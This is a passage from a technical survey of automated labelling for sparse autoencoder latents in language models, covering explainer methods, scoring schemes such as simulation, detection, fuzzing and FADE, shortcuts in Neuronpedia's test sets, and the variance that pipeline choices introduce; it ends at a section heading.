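| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 27B-IT | 238,145 of 512 tokens | 122 million | chat data |

A latent that is active on one token in a million would have about one example in the smallest of these corpora and about 120 in the largest. The type of text also affects which examples appear. If a latent responds to court judgments in general but the corpus consists of chatbot conversations, its top examples may all be users asking about parking fines.

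Paulo and colleagues measured this effect on an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. On 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, an average of 15% of the latents per layer never activated. Switching to the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data, reduced this share to 1%. Keeping RedPajama-v2 but using passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256 reduced it from 15% to 5%, so some latents activate only after a long stretch of text.

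However, a long passage doesn't help if the explainer receives only a short excerpt of it. An excerpt of 24 or 32 tokens can show a word, a phrase or a grammatical pattern, but not that a character introduced 300 tokens earlier has just returned, or that an argument contradicts an earlier one. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe latents that depend on such distant context badly, and leave them to future work. The explainer will probably describe whatever else the excerpts share, such as the names or the punctuation around the peak.

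### The explainer

EleutherAI found that stronger explainers write labels that score better. Adding step-by-step reasoning, activation values or promoted tokens did not significantly improve the scores. With these additions, the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. The main explainer was a compressed version of Llama 3 70B, so newer models might make better use of the same information.

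Many current labels come from small, cheap models, and some of the mistakes are easy to recognise. For a latent that peaks in "Monogamy", Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote only "M". For another, it listed five words that begin with "Shak" without naming the pattern, although the instructions forbid lists of tokens. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a variant of the OpenAI method that adds promoted tokens, produced one label that reads "unclear", so users can at least see that they shouldn't rely on it.

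Spelling patterns are particularly hard for explainers to label because language models process tokens, not letters. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR research programme, examined Delphi's labels for the first 50 latents in a layer of Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on tokens ending in "u", but the explainer had described "short substrings". They judged 19 of the 50 labels (38%) to be inadequate: seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the latent was mainly about the output, two were false and three were hard to read. One of the hard-to-read labels took 89 words to describe dates and times in event announcements. The researchers judged the labels themselves using strict criteria, so the 38% is a rough indication for one layer, not a general error rate.

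### Describing the output instead

The seven labels that missed an effect on the output point to a limit of writing labels from the tokens on which a latent is active. If the latent promotes a certain kind of next word, those tokens may have nothing in common. EleutherAI found a latent in a small Pythia model that was active on function words and punctuation, and the explainer found no pattern in them. The latent promoted "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun. The explainer changed its label when it was given the list of promoted tokens.

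*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) bases a labelling method on this, using a latent's promoted tokens to enrich the description that a language model writes. Paulo and colleagues say that describing the output can be simpler, because the explainer doesn't have to work out why the model activates the latent, and that it is more useful for steering. Their example is a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input.

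EleutherAI's scores measure how well a label predicts where the latent is active, so a better description of the latent's output wouldn't necessarily raise them. The lack of improvement in these scores therefore isn't strong evidence against using promoted tokens to write labels.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, dispense with both the corpus and the explainer. For latent $i$ and token $v$, they compute two scores from the weights alone:

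$$\text{input score} = e_i\cdot E_v \qquad\qquad \text{output score} = \tilde d_i\cdot U_v$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector the encoder uses to detect the latent, $E_v$ is the token's input embedding, $\tilde d_i$ is the decoder direction after the model's final normalisation, and $U_v$ is the token's column in the output matrix. A high input score means that the token itself tends to activate the latent, and a high output score means that the latent promotes the token. One latent in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B has "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" among its top output tokens, which make its concept clear enough that it hardly needs a label.

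Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of latents in the two Gemma 2 models passed all three tests on the output side. That share depends on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set so that half the latents in one layer would pass each test. The differences between layers are more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers passed on the output side, but more than half did at the last layer. On the input side, the share was high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

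They also ablated 100 passing latents per layer and measured how much the logit of each one's top token changed. In 88% to 100% of cases, the change was larger than for a non-passing latent of matched size that was active at the same position. This confirms that the output scores reflect a real effect in normal text. But the method only lists tokens. It doesn't describe when the latent is active, and it can't label a latent that tracks sarcasm or a change of topic.

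### Structured patterns

Boggust and colleagues keep the examples and the explainer but restrict the language of the label. Their "semantic regexes" are built from exact strings, words in all their forms, and categories of meaning. The explainer can combine these in sequence or as alternatives, make a part optional, or restrict the pattern to a context. A latent that is active on times followed by "p.m." gets the label `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

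The structured labels scored about as well as ordinary ones from the same explainer, GPT-4o mini, and were shorter. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 for the OpenAI method and 139 for the EleutherAI method. They also changed less often when Boggust and colleagues gave the explainer different random samples of a latent's examples. The structured labels were identical in 33.6% of comparisons, the OpenAI labels in 12.2%, and the EleutherAI labels in none. This test counts paraphrases as different, so long labels are much less likely to match.

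In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a label and wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one similar phrase that should not. For 9 of 12 latents, they did at least as well with the structured label as with the ordinary one. Given the ordinary label for times, one participant thought of the evening in general and left out "p.m.". A latent for days of the week was active mainly in full sentences, but its structured label was so brief that many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly.

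### Agents that run their own tests

In all these methods, the explainer is limited to the examples it is given, but an agent can obtain more. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA, an early agent for image models, which generates and edits images to test how a unit responds.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent for autoencoder latents, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent can look at examples from any part of the activation range, read the promoted tokens, steer the model and write test sentences. Some of these sentences should activate the latent, some should not, and some form pairs that differ only in the suspected element. Sentences about music videos showed that one latent responded to recorded evidence and not to the word "video". For another latent, Delphi's label was about the preposition "on", while the agent correctly identified nouns related to television.

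On average, though, the agent's labels scored no better than Delphi's. The agent rarely used steering, because describing the output more accurately didn't raise the scores it was trying to improve. For one latent, it tested four hypotheses and then reworded its answer 45 times for a gain of two percentage points. Each label cost $0.39 to $1.70, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times what Paulo and colleagues estimate for a standard label. That would be too expensive for a whole autoencoder but reasonable for the ten latents a study depends on.

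### Labels from natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, a tool from 2026, is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Neuronpedia found that the first model can also label a latent if it receives the latent's vector in place of an activation. This method needs no corpus or examples, and the labels sometimes matched the latents' top-activating texts.

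Neuronpedia itself calls this method unscientific. The first model was trained to describe complete activations, which combine many directions, not the vector of a single latent. It may produce a fluent description whether or not it can interpret the vector. "Sometimes" doesn't specify a success rate, and a few good examples can't establish one.

A researcher could avoid the mismatch by describing real activations from tokens where the latent is active and asking an explainer what the descriptions share. But each description would cover everything the model represents at that token, including the topic and style of the passage. Adding descriptions of nearby tokens where the latent is inactive would help the explainer distinguish what the latent represents from the rest of the context.

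## How labels are scored, and what the scores measure

A language model can write a fluent label for a latent it has misread, so most labelling pipelines also have a judge score the label by using it to predict where the latent is active. A low score may result from a bad label, a weak judge, or a latent that no short phrase fits. Test passages that make the prediction too easy may also inflate the score.

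### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is OpenAI's method from 2023. The judge predicts the latent's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation at token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the prediction, and the bars are means over all tokens of all passages. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Predictions that are all double the true activations also score 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

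Paulo and colleagues added two cheaper tests. In detection, the judge sees a passage without any marks and answers whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens carry marks, and the judge answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. If the latent is active in the passage, the marks are on active tokens. If it isn't, they are on arbitrary ones. Both tests usually report balanced accuracy:

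$$BA=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{active passages with a yes}}{\text{active passages}}+\frac{\text{inactive passages with a no}}{\text{inactive passages}}\right)$$

A judge that always answers yes scores 0.5, and one that guesses scores 0.5 on average. Some researchers instead report the AUROC, which equals this score when the judge answers only yes or no.

The three tests can reveal different errors in a label. Suppose a latent is active only on the full stop after a basketball result. The label "basketball" would get a perfect score on detection, because the judge doesn't have to identify which token activates the latent. Fuzzing could reveal the error because the marked token would be a full stop. Simulation could reveal it too, and is the only one of the three that accounts for activation strength.

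But a simulation score mixes two skills, knowing which passages activate the latent and knowing which tokens do. Suppose one passage has the activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and another has four zeros. A judge that predicts 1 throughout the active passage and 0 throughout the other gets a correlation of 0.38 with no idea which token matters. Chen separates the two parts:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)} + r_b\sqrt{v\hat v}$$

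The correlation $r_w$ compares tokens within passages, after subtracting each passage's mean, and $r_b$ compares the passage means. The quantity $v$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions. A judge that predicts the passage's true mean for every token scores exactly $\sqrt{v}$.

This matters for OpenAI's published scores because its test sets mix top-activating passages with random ones. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen found that such a judge would average 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. OpenAI's files also list each neuron's five top-activating passages first, and predicting activity on only those five scores 0.227. GPT-4 can't have exploited this order because it didn't see it, but a simulation score alone evidently doesn't show that the judge can pick out tokens.

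### Which inactive passages the test uses

An invented case shows how much depends on the inactive passages. A latent is active only on text about basketball, but its label is "sports". The judge recognises sport without error, so it answers yes on every active passage. If the inactive passages are random web text and 2% of them concern other sports, the judge is wrong on that 2%:

$$BA=\tfrac12(1+0.98)=0.99$$

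If the inactive passages are all about football, tennis and other sports, the judge is wrong on every one of them:

$$BA=\tfrac12(1+0)=0.50$$

The correct label, "basketball", would score 1.00 on both tests. With random passages, that is only 0.01 higher than the score for "sports", which is far too broad. The difference between the labels is much bigger in practice. If 0.2% of all passages are about basketball, "sports" applies to about 2.2% of passages, and the latent is active on only one in eleven of those.

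A label that is too narrow scores far lower than one that is too broad. If the label is "basketball play-offs" and 30% of the active passages are about play-offs, the balanced accuracy with random inactive passages is $\tfrac12(0.3+1)=0.65$. This asymmetry is called recall bias. A label scores higher for covering more of the active passages and loses little for covering a lot of other text too, so picking labels by this score tends to produce broad ones.

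A researcher can address this by searching for near neighbours, as with contrast sets. These are passages that resemble the active ones in topic and wording but don't activate the latent. If half of the inactive passages are random and half are about other sports, the label "sports" scores 0.745 and "basketball" still scores 1.00.

If the inactive passages are all near neighbours, a label that is too broad can score the same as one that is completely wrong. "Sports" and "cooking" both score 0.50, because a judge would answer yes on every passage with the first label and no on every passage with the second. Reporting accuracy separately for active and inactive passages distinguishes them, since "sports" gets 100% on the active passages and 0% on the inactive ones, while "cooking" gets the reverse.

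### FADE's four scores

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores to find out in which way a label and a latent fail to match.

For clarity, a language model writes texts from the label alone. The score compares the latent's activations on these texts with its activations on random natural text:

$$G=\lvert 2\cdot\mathrm{AUROC}-1\rvert$$

The score is 0 if the activations don't separate the two groups and 1 if they separate them perfectly. It is an absolute value, so a neuron that is consistently less active on the concept also scores high.

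Responsiveness uses natural passages only. The researchers draw them from the top of the latent's range and from lower down, and a language model rates each passage as not expressing, partly expressing or clearly expressing the concept. They discard the partly expressing group and compute $G$ for the other two.

Purity uses the same ratings but measures average precision. The researchers rank the passages by activation and lower the cutoff step by step. At each step $j$ they compute the recall $r_j$ and the precision $p_j$, and the score is

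$$AP=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Purity is low if many of the strongest activations are on text without the concept.

The "sports" label shows how these three scores differ. Suppose a quarter of the texts that the language model writes about sport are about basketball, and the latent is inactive on the random text. The AUROC is then 0.625, with ties counted as half, and clarity is 0.25. Suppose also that the rated sample has 1,000 passages. The latent is active on 50 of them, all about basketball, and 19 of the other 950 are about other sports. Responsiveness is then 0.72 and purity is 0.74. Purity is fairly high because every passage that activates the latent is about sport, while clarity is much lower because most of the language model's texts about sport don't activate it.

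Puri and colleagues found this pattern in a real unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". The unit was labelled "belt" and had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. Another unit responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its clarity and purity.

Faithfulness, the remaining score, concerns the output. The researchers set the latent to several multiples of its highest observed activation while the model continues random passages, and a language model judges whether each continuation contains the concept. If $R_0$ is the share that does when the latent is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any multiple, then

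$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

If steering raises the share from 5% to 24%, faithfulness is 0.2. Taking the best of several multiples biases the score slightly upwards. Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't check whether the continuations are still grammatical, and that the score can't capture a unit that suppresses a concept.

They scored labels for 1,000 random latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, in autoencoders of two sizes. The table compares Neuronpedia's labels with labels they generated with GPT-4o mini.

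| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 16k latents | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia, 65k latents | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Puri and colleagues, 16k latents | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues, 65k latents | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The comparison favours the researchers' own labels, since they used FADE to improve their labelling prompt. This bias doesn't affect the difference between the two autoencoder sizes. They suspect that latents in the larger autoencoder represent finer distinctions, which are harder to put into words. Consistent with this, labels written for the model's own neurons with the same kind of prompt had a clarity of 0.67, against 0.57 for the smaller autoencoder's latents, although the latents did better on responsiveness and purity. An approximate label is often good enough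 to recognise passages that activate a latent, but too vague to write new ones that do.

Labelling methods rank differently depending on the score used. Labels based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) scored 0.42 on clarity, about the same as Neuronpedia's, and did better on responsiveness, at 0.72, but worse on purity. Labels based on the promoted output tokens had the highest faithfulness, 0.29 against 0.21 for the other methods in the same comparison, but the lowest clarity.

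Puri and colleagues also looked at labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer that another group had trained to produce high simulation scores. The top 10% of labels by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. A label can therefore have a high simulation score even when its neuron also responds to unrelated things.

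FADE uses its own judge to rate whether passages express a concept, and these ratings matter most when the concept is rare. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and on 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it. Passages lacking the concept were twelve times as common, so even a small share of false positives among them could noticeably lower a latent's measured purity.

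### A rule that never reads the label

Chen looked for properties of the test data that reveal the answer. The main dataset is 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. Each run has about 20 active and five inactive passages.

Neuronpedia's pipeline cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the latent's peak. The peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of these passages, so that token is nearly always marked. In the inactive passages, the marks are on pseudo-random tokens. A rule that answers yes if the ninth token is marked, ignoring both the label and the words of the passage, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that served as judges averaged 0.838.

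The figure of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction of which tokens were marked. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code, and had to infer which version was in use. In that version, the random number generator restarts from the same seed each time, so the marks in inactive passages keep falling on the same positions, and almost never on the ninth. If the positions were random, the rule would score 0.880. It would still average higher than the judges, but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant majority.

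Inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average, so random placement would put a mark on the ninth token about 21% of the time. The rule would then be right on 79% of inactive passages instead of nearly all of them, which explains the lower figure.

Chen reached 0.969 with a different rule that uses only the number of marks, not their positions. Active passages have only 1.9 marks on average because the pipeline marks just their strongest tokens, but it bases the number of marks in inactive passages on the average count of all active tokens. This result is more robust than the position-based one because the counts follow from activations that Neuronpedia does store.

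How well any such rule can do depends on how much the marks differ between active and inactive passages:

$$BA\le\tfrac12(1+TV)$$

$TV$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the marks follow the same distribution in active and inactive passages and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. If a researcher copied the number and positions of the marks from active passages onto inactive ones of the same length, $TV$ would be 0 and no rule that uses only the marks could beat 0.5 on average. Chen proposes this remedy but hasn't built such a test set.

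Other pipelines have similar problems. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the peak activation can fall anywhere, so the rule about the central token scores only 0.552. Counting the marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the judges, though on only 27 runs for 12 latents. EleutherAI's current Delphi library always marks the same position in inactive passages, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. By default, Delphi also picks ten of its 50 test passages from those already shown to the explainer. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing autoencoders, uses detection without marks, so these rules don't apply to it.

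These results don't show that the judges used the shortcut. This can be tested on only 16 passages per judge, where relying on the ninth token's mark would give the wrong answer. The judges got most of these right, rejecting all five inactive passages with a mark on that token and accepting nine or ten of the eleven active passages without one. However, they tended to be more accurate on latents for which the number of marks was more informative, so they may have used the count to some extent.

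Chen also tested whether the easy passages change which latents score highest. The experiment scored 49 latents by simulation, with one commercial model, Jev, as the judge. The average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on passages cut at random positions from web text. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732, and the planned test did not show that the shortcut had reordered the latents. With one judge and 49 latents, the test could have missed a partial reordering. The two sets of passages also differ in length and in their share of inactive text, so the drop isn't due only to the position of the peak.

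Jev's scores depended on the labels. On the randomly cut passages, it scored 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with another latent's label, while the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Swapping labels is an easy control to add to any pipeline. If the score hardly changes, the judge is relying on something other than the label. For example, a small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's passages scored 0.526 on new latents, and still scored 0.438 when trained without labels.

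When a latent has several labels but few test passages, a small difference in score is not a good reason to prefer one label. Each of the 49 latents had few passages, and most had two labels. When Chen split the passages in half, the two halves disagreed about which label scored highest 25% to 31% of the time.

### How much scores depend on the pipeline

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a score changes with choices that have nothing to do with the latent. They used one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, typically with about 250 latents. They varied four things:

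- the corpus (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or program code),
- the draw, meaning which ten passages they took at random from the latent's top 100,
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini),
- the phrasing of the label, using three paraphrases of each one.

They also compared three autoencoder architectures. Gemini Flash was always the judge. The table shows the percentage of variance from each of the five sources.

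| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Phrasing | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
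| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed table. Its main text gives slightly different ones, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw in simulation on Pythia. In both, the four pipeline choices together matter far more than the architecture. If two papers report different average scores for two kinds of autoencoder, the difference could easily come from the corpus or the sampling.

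The shares in each row add up to about 100%, so they leave out the real differences between latents. For those, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation,

$$ICC=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single latent's score when the pipeline changes. A value near 1 means that the score mostly reflects the latent, and they consider anything below 0.5 poor.

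Detection scores stayed fairly consistent when the label was reworded, with an ICC of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus, but fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27. The same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, which may have inflated the detection ICCs. Scores were much less consistent when the draw changed, with ICCs of 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and slightly below zero for simulation. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents in one draw and the ten best in another shared about as many latents as two random lists of ten from the 250 would, which is 0.4 on average.

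Small test sets explain part of this. Each detection score comes from ten active and ten inactive passages, so changing one answer changes the score by 0.05. That is about as much as latents typically differed within a single draw, where the standard deviation between them was 0.05 to 0.06. Larger test sets would make the scores more reliable.

The average simulation score over all 239 Pythia latents also varied more between draws than random sampling can explain. It was 0.52 in one draw and $-0.12$ in another, but the standard error of such an average is about 0.02, so some factor that affected all the latents at once must have differed between the draws. The researchers' simulation prompt asks for one number per text, although they define the score at the level of tokens. If the correlations used only a few numbers each, they would be noisier than OpenAI's. The simulation results may therefore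 reflect this particular set-up more than simulation in general.

A difference in scores between corpora can be real, since a latent for legal phrases could reasonably score lower on program code. But scores were still unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text. van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring the same latents on several draws and reporting the ICC, along with the corpus, the explainer and the sampling method. Comparing the wording of the labels is not enough, because one latent got nearly the same label in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from $-0.18$ to 0.73.

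### Scoring the latent without a label

A label's score can't show whether a poor result is due to the label or the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid using labels. In their intruder test, a person or a language model sees five short passages and tries to pick the odd one out. The latent is active at a similar strength in four of them and inactive in the fifth. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

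The inactive passage also has highlighted tokens, roughly as many as the average active passage. This should make the number of highlighted tokens much less of a clue than it is in Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs.

The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M, and were right 65% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 78% for the strongest tenth of activations. It was over 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the latents in much the same order as the humans' scores did (rank correlation 0.85), but its accuracy was somewhat lower.

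In a variation, all five passages activate the latent, but one at a different strength. When four were from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. If strong and weak activations meant the same thing, it should have been right only 20% of the time, by chance. A label that fits the strongest activations may therefore fit the weaker ones less well.

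Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster method, which uses a small text-embedding model to check whether the active passages are close to each other. The results were mostly near chance and agreed much less with the human scores (a correlation of 0.48). This is probably because the embedding reflects the whole passage rather than the highlighted token.

The intruder test, combined with a label score, helps locate a fault. If people can spot the pattern but the label scores badly, the fault is probably in the label or the judge. If nobody can find the odd one out, a better explainer is unlikely to help. The test can't show whether the pattern is basketball or sport in general, because a random passage unrelated to sport would stand out either way.

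Even a latent with a clear pattern and an accurate label may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), cited by Chen, Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders also score well on transformers with random weights. A random model still turns each token into a particular vector, so a latent can be active on a single word, and a judge can easily predict that from a label. The label would correctly describe the text, but not anything the model does with it. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a trained model's concepts, unless it is clearly higher than the score for a random model of the same design.

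### Human labels against automatic ones

If label scores measured quality, careful work by experts should raise them. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers label latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Neuronpedia's live test and steering. They compared the researchers' labels with labels from Delphi and from their own agent on 27 latents. They report 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is the detection score alone, while the other two are averages of three scores. The table gives the like-for-like comparison.

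| Score | Human labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Latents with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

On average, then, the humans were 14 to 16 points behind, not 24 to 26. The sample is small, but the humans had the best label for only one of the 27 latents, so their deficit is unlikely to be chance. The agent's and Delphi's scores are too close to tell which is better.

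Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores may have a ceiling, because many latents have no clean description. They sorted the latents by how much of their activation falls on a single token. The best label for each latent scored an average of 91.6% on the five most concentrated latents and 76.7% on the five most spread out. This is consistent with a ceiling that varies by latent. But a ceiling can't explain why the human labels scored lower than the others. On the five most concentrated latents, where high scores were possible, the human labels averaged 70.0% and the agent's labels averaged 91.6%.

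Their other explanation is that the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, can't apply careful labels correctly. The human researchers had also looked at weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, and added qualifications to cover them. For one latent, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date", with the word in each that activates the latent, and scored 59%. Any passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the human one, so a judge that applied the human label correctly should have recognised at least as many active passages. The judge must therefore have misapplied the human label, unless many of the inactive passages contained "thus far" or "to date".

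The embedding score also supports this explanation. It uses an embedding model to measure how similar a label is to active and inactive passages, so no language model has to follow the label's instructions. The human labels score less than two points lower on this measure, but it is crude and could miss real differences in quality.

It is also possible that some of the human labels were worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better using criteria they had set themselves. One human label, about grammatical words in non-standard uses, scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, although they report that it was accurate when they tested it by hand. For a latent that anticipates words about applications, the human label described the next token and scored 55%, while Delphi's label described the input and scored 85.5%. A low detection score can be correct for a label about the output, even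 if that label is more useful for steering.

A fairer comparison would give each label to people who haven't seen the latent and ask them to pick out the active passages from a set that includes weak activations and close misses. Until someone does that, the result is better evidence about the judge than about the experts. The researchers also wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label. The script beat both Delphi and the agent without investigating the latents any further.

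## How labels depart from what latents respond to

A low score shows that a label fits a latent poorly, but not in what way. The label may be too broad or too narrow, or describe only one of several things the latent responds to. It may also fit only the strongest activations. Even a label that fits every example can mislead, because the latent may be inactive on other texts of the same kind.

### Too broad or too narrow

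Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) incidentally found overly broad labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They asked a language model to write texts similar to ones that activated a latent. In early trials, adding the latent's automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise. They give no figures for the effect, but an accurate label should have helped, or at worst changed nothing.

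Choosing labels from a fixed list can make them too broad or too narrow. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents for Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. When they steered with a latent labelled "training" and asked for a house drawn in text characters, the model drew it with the word "hypertrophy", a technical term for muscle growth. "Training" is probably too broad for that latent. Steering with another latent, labelled "cavalry", produced a sentence about a hungry horse. If the tag came from the history forum, where horses mostly appear in battles, "cavalry" may have been the closest match for a latent about horses in general.

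Steering tests the decoder direction, so these examples are only indirect evidence about when the latents are active. The language model that rated the steered texts gave both examples zero for expressing the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen list these scores as mistakes, but the model was applying the labels as written, and a text full of "hypertrophy" is a poor match for "training".

Showing the explainer some inactive text can help narrow a label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relabels latents using ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't, and also tells the explainer to consider the words before the active tokens. The benefit depends on which inactive documents are shown. If a latent responds only to basketball and 2% of documents are about other sports, ten random documents have only an 18% chance of including at least one that shows the label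 "sports" is too broad.

### Several meanings under one label

Suppose 60% of a latent's active passages are about contracts and 40% are about the weather, and the explainer labels it "contracts". With random inactive passages, a judge that applied this label perfectly would get a balanced accuracy of $\tfrac12(0.6+1)=0.8$. This is above the 76% EleutherAI reports for its own labels, so a label that misses a second meaning can still get an ordinary score.

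*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses latents to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another, and it checks both the latents and their labels. Before labelling a latent, the explainer decides whether its examples form a coherent group. In a second round, it keeps the label, replaces it or rejects the latent. The researchers then correct slightly inaccurate labels by hand and discard a latent if its label fits fewer than ten examples or the examples have nothing in common. This removes misleading labels, but it also makes the remaining latents look more coherent than the autoencoder's latents as a whole.

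Disagreement between explainers is another sign that a label may be wrong. *DECODE* (2026), a study of labelling failures in Gemma 2 9B, collects three labels for each latent and measures how well they agree. Such a comparison would flag latent 3553 in Gemma 2B, which two OpenAI models labelled as place names and a third as economic negotiations. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right, because explainers that see the same few passages can all miss a second meaning.

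### Weak activations that the label does not fit

*DECODE* also divides each latent's activations into four bands by strength and takes five examples from each, so that the strongest examples don't dominate. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a random sample, or from a fixed number of examples in each band, scored significantly better than labels written from the top examples alone. The number of examples mattered less. Going from 10 to 40 examples raised each of three average scores by 0.03 or 0.04, and 60 did no better than 40.

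Better sampling doesn't solve the problem. EleutherAI reports a balanced accuracy of 76%, but accuracy varies widely with activation strength and drops below 40% for less active latents. The lower figure is probably the accuracy on active examples alone, since a balanced accuracy below 50% would be worse than guessing.

EleutherAI then ran a harder test, in which Llama 3.1 8B received a 32-token passage and a latent's label, and had to predict whether that latent was active on the last token. The latents came from a 131,000-latent autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. For each passage, the test covered every active latent and 1,000 random inactive ones.

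| Labels and judge | Active latents correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Labels from the strongest examples | 34% |
| Labels from the whole range of strengths | 42% |
| Whole range, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge | 44% |
| Whole range, with the label's fuzzing score shown to the judge | 58% |

The judge again did better when the activation was strong. A judge almost nine times as large scored only two percentage points higher, while the smaller judge scored 16 points higher when given information on how reliable each label was. The labels were also a poor guide to activation strength. When the judge rated how active a latent was from 0 to 9, its ratings correlated with the actual activations at only 0.16 to 0.21.

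The judge was right about 90% of the time on inactive latents. Only around 50 of the 131,000 latents are active at a typical token, so a 10% error rate would produce about 13,000 false positives. EleutherAI estimates that with a 50% cutoff on the judge's confidence, the judge would predict 9,000 active latents. Only about 20 of those predictions would be correct, covering 40% of the latents that are actually active.

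Missing the weak activations may do limited harm if the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour. EleutherAI ran the model on reconstructions that used only the most active 20% of the active latents at each token. This changed the model's predictions by the same order of magnitude as using all the active latents did. But the weak activations matter to a researcher whose concept appears only among them.

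### Texts that fit the label but leave the latent inactive

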